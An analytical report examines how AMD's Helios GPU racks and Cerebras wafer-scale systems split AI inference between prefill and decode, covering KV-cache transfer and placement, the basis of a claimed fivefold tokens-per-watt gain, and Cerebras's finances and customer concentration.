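Each request must move from the Helios rack to the wafers before they can start generating its answer. In July, AMD (2026) and Cerebras called this a single integrated workflow but explained little beyond which machine handles which stage. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) noted that they didn't name the network between the two machines. Cerebras has since described much of the software. In November, Talpade listed the parts of the system that Cerebras runs with AMD Instinct GPUs, but didn't say whether those GPUs were in Helios racks. On 1 December, Cerebras announced a similar pairing with Nvidia's GPUs. Some details of that system probably apply to AMD's too, because both use Cerebras's KV Portal software to transfer the cache.

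| Step | What happens | What the companies have said |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Software picks the GPUs and the wafers for a request | Cerebras describes the software but not its rule for choosing |
| Prefill | The GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache | Both companies describe this |
| Transfer | KV Portal sends the cache to the wafers | Cerebras describes the method; the timing is an inference |
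| Placement | Each wafer receives the cache for the layers it holds | An inference from how Cerebras lays out large models |
| Decode | The wafers generate the answer as a pipeline | Cerebras describes this |
| Next prompt | The GPUs reuse the earlier cache and process only the new text | An inference from how such systems generally work |

### Routing and prefill

A request first reaches a router, which directs traffic to groups of prefill and decode machines and tracks their capacity and health. Routers usually pick the machine with the least work, keep a whole session on the same machine, or look for one that already has part of the prompt in its cache, according to slides from the storage industry group SNIA (2025). The Nvidia version takes the cache into account, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). The AMD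 version probably does something similar, since a coding agent sends nearly the same prompt with every call.

The GPUs then run prefill with an open-source inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang and cache each layer's keys and values in their HBM. The last layer also produces the first token of the answer, so the GPUs could in principle return it to the user while the cache is still being sent to the wafers.

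### How large is the transfer?

Kimi K2.6, the model behind the companies' July estimate, has 61 layers, as did the earlier Kimi K2. K2 compresses each token's keys and values into 576 numbers per layer. If K2.6 does the same and stores each number in two bytes, one token's cache takes up about 70 KB:

61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

A 100,000-token prompt then produces about 7 GB. A network link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second, so the transfer takes 0.14 seconds. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras was already running Kimi K2.6 without GPUs in May, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second. At that speed, the wafers could generate about 138 tokens during the transfer.

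Real links don't reach their nominal rate. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, list transfer rates for Mooncake, a system for storing and moving KV caches. The rate is 87 GB per second over four 200-gigabit links, which is 87% of the maximum, and 190 GB per second over eight 400-gigabit links, which is less than half. At those efficiencies, the transfer would take 0.16 to 0.30 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link.

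The machines can support much faster connections. Each GPU in a Helios rack has up to 2.4 terabits per second of network bandwidth, and each CS-3 can receive 1.2 terabits per second. With the model spread over 13 wafers, each wafer needs the cache for at most five layers, about 0.58 GB, which it could receive in 4 milliseconds if the GPUs sent it fast enough. The actual delay therefore depends on how much network bandwidth Cerebras installs between the racks and how busy the network is. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out that a congested link or a queue for the decode machines can cancel out the time that specialised hardware saves.

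Leaving the cache in the Helios rack would be far slower, because the wafers need all of it for every token. Fetching 7 GB over a 400-gigabit-per-second link each time would limit them to about seven tokens per second.

### Sending the cache during prefill

KV Portal uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network hardware reads or writes another machine's memory directly. The Nvidia version runs on the GPUs and sends the data over Ethernet. Cerebras hasn't said when the transfer starts, but AMD's own software for moving caches between GPUs shows the options. AMD and the company Embedded LLM describe that software in vLLM's *Next-Level Inference*.

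In one mode, the decode machine waits until prefill is complete, then receives the cache's location and fetches the cache, so the whole transfer adds to the time to first token. In the default mode, the router notifies both machines at once, and the prefill machine sends each layer's part of the cache as soon as it has computed that layer.

AMD hasn't published a prefill time for Kimi, but if a 100,000-token prompt takes one second, each layer takes about 16 milliseconds to compute. Each layer produces 115 MB of cache, which takes 2.3 milliseconds to send at 50 GB per second, so it arrives long before the next layer's cache is ready. If the GPUs send each layer's cache as soon as it is ready, only the last layer's 2.3 milliseconds adds to the user's wait, compared with 141 milliseconds if they send everything at the end.

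The saving may be smaller for long prompts. GPU engines usually process a long prompt in chunks, running each chunk through all the layers before starting the next. AMD's software then sends none of the cache until the last chunk. If the chunks are 8,000 tokens long, the last one takes about 80 milliseconds in this example, so about 60 milliseconds of the 7 GB transfer is left when prefill ends. Software that sent each chunk's cache as soon as it was ready would avoid this, and KV Portal may work that way.

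Sending the cache early also ties up memory on the decode machine, which has to reserve space before prefill begins. The networking company DriveNets (2026) objects that this leaves expensive memory idle. On a wafer, that memory is SRAM. At 981 tokens per second, the median 214-token answer in Zhu and colleagues' records takes 0.22 seconds. If the wafers reserved space for the whole of a one-second prefill, that space would be idle for about four-fifths of the time it was reserved. Fetching the cache after prefill wastes much less SRAM but brings back the full delay. A compromise would be to start sending late in prefill, when the wafers are about to have room.

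### Placing the cache on the wafers

*How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how Cerebras lays out a large model across wafers, using Kimi K3 as an example. K3 has about three trillion weights in 93 layers, and each layer takes up about 16 GB. In 24 of the layers, the model caches keys and values for every token, so Cerebras puts one such layer on a wafer and leaves the wafer's other 28 GB of memory for the cache. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which keeps a small record that doesn't grow with the prompt, so two of these layers fit on one wafer. The whole model needs 59 wafers.

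This layout keeps almost every layer on a single wafer. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras has no workable alternative, because the links between wafers are too slow to split one layer's experts across several wafers. The GPUs therefore have to divide the cache by layer and send each wafer its part.

If K2.6 caches every token in all 61 layers, as K2 does, the number of wafers determines how many users' caches fit. The table below gives upper limits on the number of users with 100,000 tokens of context each. These limits assume 8.5 GB of weights per layer and leave no memory for other weights or working data.

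| Layers per wafer | Wafers | SRAM left on each wafer | One user's cache on each wafer | Most users at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 1.5 GB | 0.58 GB | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 GB | 0.46 GB | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 18.5 GB | 0.35 GB | 53 |
| 2 | 31 | 27 GB | 0.23 GB | 117 |

Going from 16 wafers to 31 raises the number of users more than fivefold, because the weights take up the same total space and all the extra SRAM can hold caches. In Chieng's example, each cached number takes one byte instead of two. Doing the same for K2.6 would roughly double the number of users and halve the size of the transfer.

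The number of users also affects how many wafers are busy. A single request would leave all but one wafer in the pipeline idle, so Cerebras gives each stage a different request or a small batch of them, with the usual tradeoff between throughput and speed. With only two users, at most two of the 13 wafers can work at once. Chieng adds that in production the stages are much smaller than a layer, so filling the pipeline takes even more requests.

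The wafers can therefore use the time they save on prefill only if they have enough SRAM for more answers in progress.

### The next prompt in an agent session

After running a tool, an agent sends the whole conversation back as a new prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' records, that prompt typically contained about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new ones. The companies haven't described how they handle these prompts, but the amount of work depends mainly on which machines still have the cache for the earlier context.

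If the Helios rack has kept its copy, the GPUs need to process only the new text. But they lack the keys and values for the previous answer, because the wafers computed those. Talpade writes that KV Portal transfers data "between" the prefill and decode engines, which could mean in both directions. If it sends data only to the wafers, the GPUs can process the previous answer as part of the prompt, which takes little computation for a typical answer of 214 tokens.

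If the wafers have also kept their copy of the cache, Helios sends only the part for the new tokens, about 61 MB, which takes roughly a millisecond over a 400-gigabit link. If they have deleted it, Helios must send the whole cache, about 8.4 GB, which takes 0.17 seconds. Sending it layer by layer during prefill would save little time, because prefill for 875 new tokens finishes almost immediately. Generating the 214-token answer takes 0.22 seconds, so the transfer would add about three-quarters to the generation time on every call.

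A session waiting for a tool occupies SRAM without producing tokens. On the 16-wafer layout, about 18 paused sessions of this size would fill the spare memory. Most tools finish quickly but a few are very slow, so it would make sense for the wafers to keep a paused session's cache briefly and delete it if the tool is still running, and for Helios to keep its copy much longer. A Helios rack with one copy of Kimi has room for about 3,500 sessions of this size.

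Even that may be too small for a large service. According to a Mooncake talk for the IRTF, a research body linked to the IETF, a system with a larger cache can reuse a larger share of its prompts, and a service needs about a petabyte. That is more than 30 times the free memory in one Helios rack. Operators therefore move older caches to cheaper memory or storage. Nvidia's Dynamo software does this in the Nvidia pairing, but Cerebras hasn't said what does it in the AMD pairing.

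### Matching two makers' software

The wafers can use the cache only if their software reads it in the same format the GPUs' software wrote it in. SGLang, for example, divides each GPU's cache memory into fixed-size pages, and one request's pages may be scattered anywhere in that memory. Before AMD's software makes its first transfer between two machines, the machines exchange the addresses of their caches, the block size and the spacing of each layer's data. They reuse this information for later requests.

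That exchange is fairly simple when both machines are GPUs running the same engine. A wafer's memory is split among its cores, with 49 KB for each, so there is no single large memory to write into. One Kimi layer's cache for a 100,000-token prompt would fill the memory of about 2,400 cores, even if they held no weights. Software has to translate the GPUs' pages into positions on the wafer quickly enough to keep up with the network.

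The number formats may also differ. If the GPUs store the cache in 8 bits and the wafers use 16, or the reverse, one side has to convert it. Rounding to fewer bits introduces small errors into the cache, which the model reads at every step of the answer. An operator would have to check each model for loss of quality.

Cerebras offers other data-centre operators either its full software stack, including the router and a prefill engine, or only the decode engine and KV Portal, to which they connect their own software. The smaller package also includes a mock decode machine for testing and a worked example of the connection. Cerebras runs the AMD service in its own cloud, so it presumably uses the full stack there.

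The CS-4 should make the physical connection easier. Xie and colleagues describe a new module that converts Cerebras's own signals to standard Ethernet. Technicians can replace the module on site, so Cerebras can adopt a new network standard without redesigning the machine.

### How many GPUs for each wafer?

An operator has to buy both kinds of machine before knowing exactly what customers will send. The right ratio depends on how many new prompt tokens arrive for each output token, which can vary widely. Based on the medians from Zhu and colleagues, the GPUs process about four prompt tokens per output token when the earlier cache is available, and would process about 560 if they had to process the whole prompt again. A change in how long the operator keeps old caches could therefore change the amount of prefill needed by a factor of more than 100, even if customers' behaviour stayed the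 same.

Pairing different chips has a serious weakness, according to Xie and colleagues. The operator fixes the ratio of one chip to the other when ordering the hardware, which then has to last five years or more. The researchers point out that demand has already shifted twice. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, increased the work of decode, and then agents that reuse their caches reduced the work of prefill. An operator that uses only GPUs can reassign them between prefill and decode as traffic changes.

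The problem is probably less severe than this suggests, because both machines have other uses. NVIDIA (2026) says that operators can move spare GPUs in the Nvidia pairing to other workloads. Spare Helios GPUs could likewise serve customers who want cheaper tokens at ordinary speed. If there are too few GPUs, the wafers can do some of the prefill, as they did before the partnership, but this loses some of the efficiency that justified buying the GPUs.

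Cerebras's engineers treat the ratio as an open design question. The abstract for the QCon San Francisco talk lists it alongside keeping capacity interchangeable as load shifts and handling failures without interrupting answers in progress. If one wafer in a pipeline stops working, every request in that pipeline loses the cache for several layers. If Helios still has its copies, it can send them again to a spare wafer, which is much quicker than repeating prefill. The GPUs would still have to recompute the cache for the unfinished answer.

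### Origins of the method, and the evidence for it

Researchers developed the split between prefill and decode in 2023 and 2024. Splitwise, a paper from the University of Washington and Microsoft, considered using newer GPUs for prompts and older ones for generation. DistServe showed in 2024 that the split can help a service meet its latency targets for both the first token and later ones, and it took the network into account when placing the two groups of machines. Mooncake, which Moonshot AI built to serve its Kimi models, added a large shared store of KV caches.

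AMD and Embedded LLM tested the effect of splitting prefill and decode while using the same hardware for both. They ran Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on eight of AMD's older MI300X GPUs, with 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The split system used four GPUs for prefill and four for decode. The main baseline also had two groups of four, but each group did both stages. A request counted as successful if the first token came within a second and the gaps between later tokens stayed under 50 milliseconds.

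With eight requests arriving per second, 73 of 100 succeeded on the split system and 30 on the baseline. AMD and Embedded LLM call this a 2.5-fold gain in "goodput", which they define as the highest request rate at which requests meet both targets, but they compare successes at a single rate. The gain looks larger by their definition. The split system met both targets for every request up to about 5.5 requests per second. The baseline did so at 0.5 requests per second, but at one per second only about 60% of its requests met both targets.

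The gain also depends on the latency targets. The baseline failed mainly because many of its gaps between tokens were around 150 milliseconds, and a looser limit on those gaps would have let many of those requests pass. The split system's failures were all due to slow first tokens. The vLLM project advises against splitting when the wait for the first token matters most, and says there is little need for it when prompts are short and requests are few.

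*SPAD* (2025) proposes specialised chips for prefill and decode. Its prefill chip has more arithmetic capacity and cheaper memory than Nvidia's H100 GPU, while its decode chip keeps the fast memory but has less arithmetic capacity. In simulations based on records of real traffic, a cluster of the two chips matched the performance of an H100 cluster at 19 to 41% lower hardware cost. Either chip can also run the other's stage, and when the simulated workload changed, reassigning chips kept the saving at 11 to 43%. Neither chip has been built, and the two designs are far more alike than an Instinct GPU and a wafer-scale engine. The result supports matching the hardware to the stage, but it provides little evidence about the cost of connecting two makers' machines.

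Splitting a request between GPUs and wafers adds a transfer delay, but the wafers soon make up for it when compared with an ordinary GPU service. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU cloud, which implies about 146 tokens per second for that cloud. At those speeds, the wafers save nearly 6 milliseconds per token and make up for a 0.14-second transfer after about 24 tokens. The split service generates tokens no faster than Cerebras machines working alone, so compared with those machines, the user gains only if the GPUs finish prefill sooner by more than the transfer time, or if the extra capacity shortens the queue. Most of the benefit goes to the operator, who can serve more users with the same wafers.

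When it announced its partnership with Amazon in March, Cerebras (2026) wrote that splitting prefill and decode between machines is ideal for large, stable workloads. Most customers, it wrote, run a mix of workloads with varying proportions of prefill and decode, for which running both stages on one machine "is still ideal". It expected most customers to want both options and to send each workload to whichever suited it. By November, Talpade was describing plans to deploy the split across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027. Cerebras may now plan to use the split so widely because a large cloud can combine many customers' requests into steadier traffic than any one customer produces.

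## What does the claim of five times more tokens per watt rest on?

The fivefold claim rests on a calculation that AMD and Cerebras made in July 2026, when Cerebras was still planning to install its first Helios racks. The only description of it is a two-sentence footnote to AMD's press release. AMD Performance Labs and Cerebras modelled Kimi K2.6 on a system of Helios racks and wafers and on wafers alone, then compared how many tokens per second each would produce per kilowatt "at a comparable interactivity point", meaning at roughly the same speed for each user. Other configurations may give different results, according to the footnote.

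### What is missing from the footnote

Modelling is a normal way to size a system that doesn't exist yet, but the result depends on the inputs. The companies didn't publish the length of the prompts or answers, the number of users in a batch, the number format or the number of machines. They also didn't say whether the power figure includes cooling and networking.

AMD gives far more detail about its own tests. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark*, which covers the older MI355X GPU, specifies 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers, 4 to 128 simultaneous requests, and a 4-bit number format. Another laboratory could use these details to repeat the tests, which nobody outside the two companies can do with the July calculation.

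The number of wafers alone could account for a fivefold gain. On 13 wafers, Kimi leaves room for about two users with 100,000 tokens of context each. On 16 wafers, it leaves room for about 21, more than eight times as many per wafer. If the companies modelled the wafer-only system with 13 wafers and the joint system with 16, most of the gain would come from the three extra wafers rather than from Helios. Nothing suggests they did this, but the footnote doesn't rule it out.

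The ratio also depends on the speed at which the systems are compared. Near the wafer-only system's maximum speed, its throughput is close to zero, so even a slightly faster system would look many times more efficient. "Up to" suggests that five is the top of a range, but the companies didn't give the rest of the range or the speed at which the fivefold gain applies.

The baseline also limits the figure, which indicates how much Cerebras might gain by adding Helios racks to its wafers, but not whether the joint system beats Nvidia's machines or Helios alone. GPUs can't reach very high speeds, so no comparison with them is possible there. 网易's *Cerebras电话会* (2026), a Chinese report of Cerebras's November results call, says Feldman put that range at 800 to 2,000 tokens per second and considered Cerebras clearly more economical above about 250 to 300. So even by his account, a customer who needs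 only 200 tokens per second might do better with GPUs.

TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* objects to the choice of model, arguing that Kimi is close to the worst case for a wafer-only system because it needs so many wafers. But the joint system needs just as many. Kimi's size matters mainly because it leaves little SRAM for caches, which makes any memory freed from prefill more valuable.

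Kimi's sparse design, on the other hand, probably reduces the gain. Each prompt token uses only a small part of the weights, so the wafers that hold the model have plenty of arithmetic capacity for the prefill. A smaller model that used all its weights for every token would give each wafer more prefill work, so it is not clear that using Kimi favours the joint system. The companies only modelled the two systems for the July calculation, although TechRadar describes it as internal testing.

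### Five times what?

Cerebras was already using the number five before it announced the AMD partnership, and it has since applied it to several different quantities.

| Date in 2026 | Chips used for prefill | What would rise up to fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Amazon's Trainium | High-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint |
| 26 March | Amazon's Trainium | Throughput, compared with running both stages on one system |
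| 23 July | AMD's Helios | Tokens per second per watt |
| 12 August, results | AMD's Helios | Throughput at Cerebras's usual speed |
| 12 August, call | AMD's Helios | Tokens per CS system |
| 16 November | GPUs, with no maker named | Throughput |

These quantities differ because the prefill chips also take up power and space. Suppose that 100 CS-3s draw 2.5 megawatts, and Cerebras adds GPUs that draw another 625 kilowatts. If total output rises fivefold, each CS-3 produces five times as many tokens. But total power rises by a quarter, so tokens per watt rise only fourfold. A fivefold gain per watt would require 6.25 times the output. If the GPUs drew as much power as the CS-3s, five times the output would mean only 2.5 times as many tokens per watt.

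The July claim is therefore the most demanding of the AMD versions. On the August call, which Zhitong Finance reproduces, Feldman argued that more tokens per CS system also means more tokens per watt. This is true only if output rises by a larger factor than power, and the gain per watt is always smaller than the gain per system. SiliconANGLE says that the fivefold gain lets "the same infrastructure" serve more users, which blurs the same distinction because the joint system also needs the Helios racks.

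Cerebras's change of wording in August may be a return to its usual measure rather than a retreat, because it had described the Amazon system in terms of throughput since March. In its August results, Cerebras promised "the same 5x throughput benefits" for Amazon's service. Two different prefill chips should give the same gain in tokens per CS system. Once other chips have taken over all the prefill, the gain for each wafer depends on how much prefill it used to do, not on who makes the other chips. Tokens per watt do depend on the other chips, so there is no such reason to expect the same figure for Trainium and Helios.

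### How a fivefold gain could arise

A simple model shows what a fivefold gain would require. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the companies' calculation. Suppose that a share p of a wafer-only fleet is busy with prefill and the rest with decode. Cerebras then adds enough GPUs to take over all the prefill, and they draw h watts for each watt that the wafers draw. The whole fleet can now decode, so output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p), while power rises by a factor of 1 + h:

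gain per watt = 1 ÷ ((1 − p)(1 + h))

If h is 0.25, a fivefold gain requires p to be 0.84, meaning that 84 of every 100 wafers in the original fleet would have been processing prompts and 16 generating answers. At this value of h, one Helios rack drawing its full 246 kilowatts would serve about 40 CS-3s.

The two inputs are linked, however, because more prefill requires more GPUs. In this example, output rises 6.25 times, and the prefill work rises with it. The GPUs have to do 5.25 times as much prefill as the entire original fleet could have done, on a quarter of its power. They would need to do 21 times as much prefill per watt as the wafers. If r stands for this ratio, the formula becomes

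gain per watt = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ r)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole job when only one part of it gets faster. The gain per watt can't exceed r, however much prefill there is.

Published specifications give a rough idea of r. Xie and colleagues calculate that a WSE-3 can do 15.6 quadrillion ordinary 16-bit operations per second, an eighth of the advertised sparse figure. At about 25 kilowatts, that is 0.62 quadrillion per kilowatt. Helios at its power limit does about 11.8 quadrillion per kilowatt with 4-bit numbers, 5.7 with 8-bit and 1.5 with 16-bit, which are about 19, 9 and 2.3 times the wafer's 16-bit rate.

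| Share of the wafer-only fleet doing prefill | Gain per CS system | Gain per watt, 4-bit prefill | Gain per watt, 8-bit prefill | Gain per watt, 16-bit prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 84% | 6.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

On these figures, a fivefold gain per watt is possible only if prefill dominates the workload and the GPUs use low-precision arithmetic. No workload would reach it with 16-bit prefill. The companies probably assumed 4-bit arithmetic for at least part of the work, since Kimi's weights are in 4 bits and AMD ran its Kimi tests in a 4-bit format.

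Real values of r could be quite different. Neither machine reaches its theoretical peak, and the shortfall in prefill may differ between a wafer and a GPU. The wafers might also skip some multiplications or use a number format with fewer bits, either of which would reduce Helios's advantage. If a Helios rack draws less than 246 kilowatts in use, its advantage is larger.

### Which workloads would gain?

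Prefill's share of wafer time depends on how many new prompt tokens arrive for each output token and how much less wafer time a prompt token takes than an output token. The companies haven't published either number. Suppose, for illustration, that wafers can process 100 prompt tokens in the time they need for one output token.

Without a cache, the coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' records have about 560 prompt tokens for every output token. Prefill would then take up 85% of the fleet, and Helios would raise tokens per watt about fivefold with 4-bit arithmetic. With a cache, the ratio is about four to one, so prefill would take up 4% of the fleet and the gain would also be about 4%. Even if the wafers could process only 10 prompt tokens in the time they take to produce one output token, the gain with a cache would be less than 40%.

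The fivefold figure therefore depends heavily on what the companies assumed about caching. Long prompts alone don't guarantee a large gain. Activant Capital, an investment firm, cites SemiAnalysis data on about 432,000 coding-agent requests with a median prompt of 96,300 tokens, but most of such a prompt usually repeats the previous one.

A wafer-only system can reuse caches too. According to Xie and colleagues, each CS-3 comes with a separate server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for storing them. The 16 servers in a 16-wafer Kimi system could together hold more than 11,000 sessions of 119,000 tokens. If AMD and Cerebras assumed that the wafer-only system processes every prompt from the beginning, they greatly understated how efficient the baseline can be.

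Summarising long documents that the system hasn't seen before would benefit most, because the input is a lot of new text and the output is short. A chatbot with short prompts would gain little, as would a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens about a brief question. Coding agents, the companies' main target, could gain a lot or a little, depending on how often their caches persist between calls.

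### Memory, interruptions and overhead

The simple model assumes that the wafers have enough memory for the additional answers. If each user's speed stays the same, five times the output means five times as many answers in progress, and each one needs its KV cache in SRAM. This isn't a problem if the original fleet has separate wafers for prefill and decode, because each wafer that switches to decode adds its own memory. But the usual wafer-only system runs both stages on the same wafers, and SRAM may limit the number of answers before processing time does.

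In that case, moving prefill to Helios helps by freeing memory. While a wafer processes a prompt, the growing cache takes up SRAM before the user receives any tokens. Suppose prefill takes one second and a typical agent's answer of 214 tokens takes 0.22 seconds. The cache averages half its final size during prefill, so the request uses as much memory as a full cache held for 0.72 seconds. If Helios does the prefill and sends the finished cache in 0.14 seconds, this falls to 0.29 seconds. The same SRAM could then handle about 2.5 times as many requests. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, the gain would be only about 20%, because decode accounts for most of the time the cache is in memory.

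This memory saving doesn't multiply the gains in the table, because either time or memory runs out first, and easing one limit helps only until the other is reached.

Separating the stages also prevents a new prompt from interrupting answers in progress, as Cerebras argued in March. To guarantee each user a certain speed, an operator of a wafer-only system may have to keep some capacity free for when several long prompts arrive together. If the companies took this into account, the gain could be larger than the simple model predicts, particularly at high speeds.

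Overheads reduce the gain. SemiAnalysis' *Disaggregated inference* warns that routing requests and transferring caches can make a split system slower than an ordinary one if the network is weak or the software is immature. The simple model leaves out these overheads and assumes that Cerebras buys exactly the right number of GPUs and keeps them all busy.

### Does decode hold most of the work?

On the August call, Feldman said decode is the harder technical problem and involves most of the computational work. This seems to contradict the fivefold claim, which in the simple model requires prefill to take up more than 80% of a wafer-only fleet.

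If he meant arithmetic, he was wrong for most of the traffic the companies have in mind. Apart from looking back at earlier text, a model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one. With four new prompt tokens for every output token, prefill therefore accounts for about 80% of the arithmetic. Amazon (2026), announcing its own partnership with Cerebras, calls decode "computationally light" but adds that it typically takes up most of the inference time.

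If decode also took up most of a wafer-only fleet's time, p would be less than 0.5 and moving prefill to GPUs could at most double each wafer's output. But Amazon may have been describing how long one user waits, not how much of the machine that user occupies. Many users share the wafers during decode, so a user who waits a long time may take up only a small part of the wafers' capacity.

Feldman's statement fits the fivefold claim if he meant the amount of hardware in the joint system. With h at 0.25, the wafers draw 80% of the power, so most of the hardware is doing decode. Prefill needs much less hardware than in the wafer-only fleet because the GPUs do it far more efficiently. In Zhitong Finance's translation, he refers specifically to the split system, which supports this reading, though a machine translation is weak evidence for exact wording. He also had a commercial reason to emphasise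 decode, because Cerebras supplies that part.

### Tests since July

Neither company has published a measured result for the joint system. Three days after the announcement, eWeek wrote that the design was unproven outside the companies' modelling, and this was still true in early December. NetEase's report of the November call says that using AMD's GPUs for prefill and CS-3s for decode greatly increased output per megawatt, but gives no figure. Cerebras still promises "up to 5x higher throughput" in the abstract for its 16 November talk at QCon San Francisco, without measurements.

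The closest independent evidence is Artificial Analysis's test of Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras machines alone, which measured speed but not power. Digital Today reports that, with a 10,000-token prompt, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to finish a 500-token answer, while Moonshot AI's own service took 163.7 seconds. At the measured 981 tokens per second, 500 tokens take about half a second. If the other five seconds were all prefill, Helios would have a great deal of work to take over.

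Cerebras's 5.6 seconds were probably mostly decode, because Kimi can write out its reasoning before it answers. The median service in the test ran at about 43 tokens per second. At that speed, Moonshot's service would have generated about 7,000 tokens in its 163.7 seconds. Cerebras, at its own higher speed, could have generated about 5,500 in 5.6 seconds. Moonshot's actual speed may have differed from the median, but the two totals are close enough to suggest that both services spent most of their time generating reasoning. If so, prefill was a small part of the wait for a 10,000-token prompt, and faster prefill would have saved the user little time. The test doesn't show how much of the wafers' total capacity went to prefill, or what would happen with prompts ten times as long.

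## What does each company gain, and how did investors and analysts respond?

Cerebras has promised more computing capacity than it has space to install. 网易 reports that by November 2026 it had signed contracts for about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity, due by the end of 2027. It has agreed to supply OpenAI alone with 750 megawatts over several years, under a deal that Cerebras (2026) valued at more than $20 billion in its first-quarter results. A data centre's power supply is fixed, so Cerebras can earn more from each site only by producing more tokens per megawatt or charging more per token.

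### More tokens from a fixed power supply

Andrew Feldman told analysts in August that adding Helios lets each CS system serve more users at once without slowing any of them down. Each system then brings in more revenue, and each token costs less to produce. He added that the extra output would help Cerebras work through its backlog of orders while data-centre space is scarce.

But the Helios racks also use some of the site's power. If Cerebras gives them a fifth of the power at a one-megawatt site, a fivefold gain per CS-3 becomes a fourfold gain for the site. If each CS-3 produced less than 1.25 times as many tokens as before, the site would produce fewer tokens than it did without the GPUs. That could happen if Cerebras bought racks to handle long new prompts and customers mostly sent prompts that were already in the cache.

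Judging by the OpenAI contract, which is worth at least $27 million per megawatt over its life, the 200 kilowatts given to GPUs in this example could otherwise bring in about $5.3 million. Revenue from the racks has to cover that amount as well as their price.

A large gain would also let Cerebras cut its prices. Feldman said the split would open the market to more price-sensitive customers, who have had little reason so far to pay extra for speed. If a site's output rose fourfold, Cerebras could halve its price per token and still double the site's revenue, provided it found enough buyers.

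Feldman also wants to sell CS systems to operators who already own GPUs and could use some of them for prefill. He told analysts that some of the newer cloud companies now buy from several chip makers and some use only AMD. AMD's existing customers are therefore an obvious market for Cerebras, and a tested combination with Instinct GPUs should make selling to them easier.

### Dependence on OpenAI

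On 30 June 2026, Cerebras had a $25.4 billion backlog of contracted work, about 29 times the core revenue it then expected for all of 2026. Most of the backlog comes from OpenAI. Feldman's examples of growth elsewhere included six second-quarter deals of more than $30 million each. At that minimum, they would total $180 million, less than 1% of the OpenAI contract.

OpenAI also helps to finance Cerebras. It lent the company $1 billion in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million*. Cerebras's chief financial officer, Robert Komin, told analysts that the company's largest customer would also reimburse much of the remaining cost of building data centres. This helps Cerebras expand, but it also means that trouble with OpenAI would hurt both its revenue and funding.

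Cerebras might not keep the gain from Helios under this contract. It describes the deal in megawatts, and in November Komin gave the capacity that could be cancelled for late delivery as a share of the promised megawatts. If OpenAI pays for capacity rather than for tokens, it would get the extra tokens from each megawatt at no extra charge. Cerebras would then benefit mainly from sales to other customers, or when it next negotiates a price with OpenAI. Feldman's claim that the split helps clear the backlog makes more sense if the contract sets an amount of output.

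In November Feldman also denied a rumour that Cerebras systems could not run OpenAI's Astra model for technical reasons, NetEase reports. He said they could support models of that size and larger. The rumour was damaging because much of Cerebras's backlog depends on OpenAI wanting to run its newest models on wafers. Model size is a real constraint, since a larger model needs more wafers just to hold its weights.

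On the August call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked about customer concentration. He guessed that Amazon might contribute $1 billion or more in 2027, and asked whether Amazon and OpenAI would together make up two-thirds of Cerebras's revenue. Feldman gave no figure. He said OpenAI's share would fall over time but would still be an important part of revenue in 2027. He added that investors had also worried about concentration when Cerebras depended on government customers and, later, on a single sovereign cloud contract.

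Cerebras has since made deals with two large cloud companies. In October it agreed with Oracle to offer its inference through Oracle's cloud in 2027, but the companies gave no equipment volumes, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*. Feldman expects the service to start in the summer. On 12 November he announced an agreement with Microsoft. He told CNBC that the companies had signed it in October and that revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Neither deal is reported to involve AMD's racks.

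The backlog rose only to $26.1 billion by 30 September. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, writes that this small increase does little to settle concerns that the new cloud deals are small. But the figure is little evidence of the size of the Microsoft and Oracle deals, because both date from October, after the quarter ended. Cerebras had also lowered the figure to account for expected compensation to OpenAI for late deliveries. The December figure, due with the next results, will be a better guide.

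### Thin margins

Cerebras reported a core gross margin of 40.6% for the second quarter, meaning it kept about 41 cents of each dollar of core revenue after the direct costs of hardware and cloud services. Under standard accounting rules, the margin was 14.2%, and on hardware alone it was 1.8%.

Most of the difference comes from the warrants that Cerebras grants to some large customers. Standard accounting subtracts their value from revenue as a discount. The core figures add it back, which accounted for $44 million of the $85 million in core gross profit in the second quarter. Without that adjustment, the core margin would have been about 25%. Cerebras pays no cash for the warrants, but they dilute its shareholders' ownership.

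The margin also fell because of a temporary capacity shortage, which led Cerebras to rent back some of the systems it had sold to cloud customers. Komin said this lowered the core margin by about five percentage points, from a level close to the first quarter's 46.5%. He expected the margin to improve as Cerebras opened sites with its own systems, and the company later forecast 47 to 49% for the fourth quarter.

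The long-term target is 60% or more. Komin expected to reach it partly through higher prices for fast tokens, cheaper components and a large rise in throughput. He also counted on avoiding HBM, whose price is putting pressure on competitors, although the Helios racks contain it. Feldman said in November that he expected the memory shortage to last until 2028.

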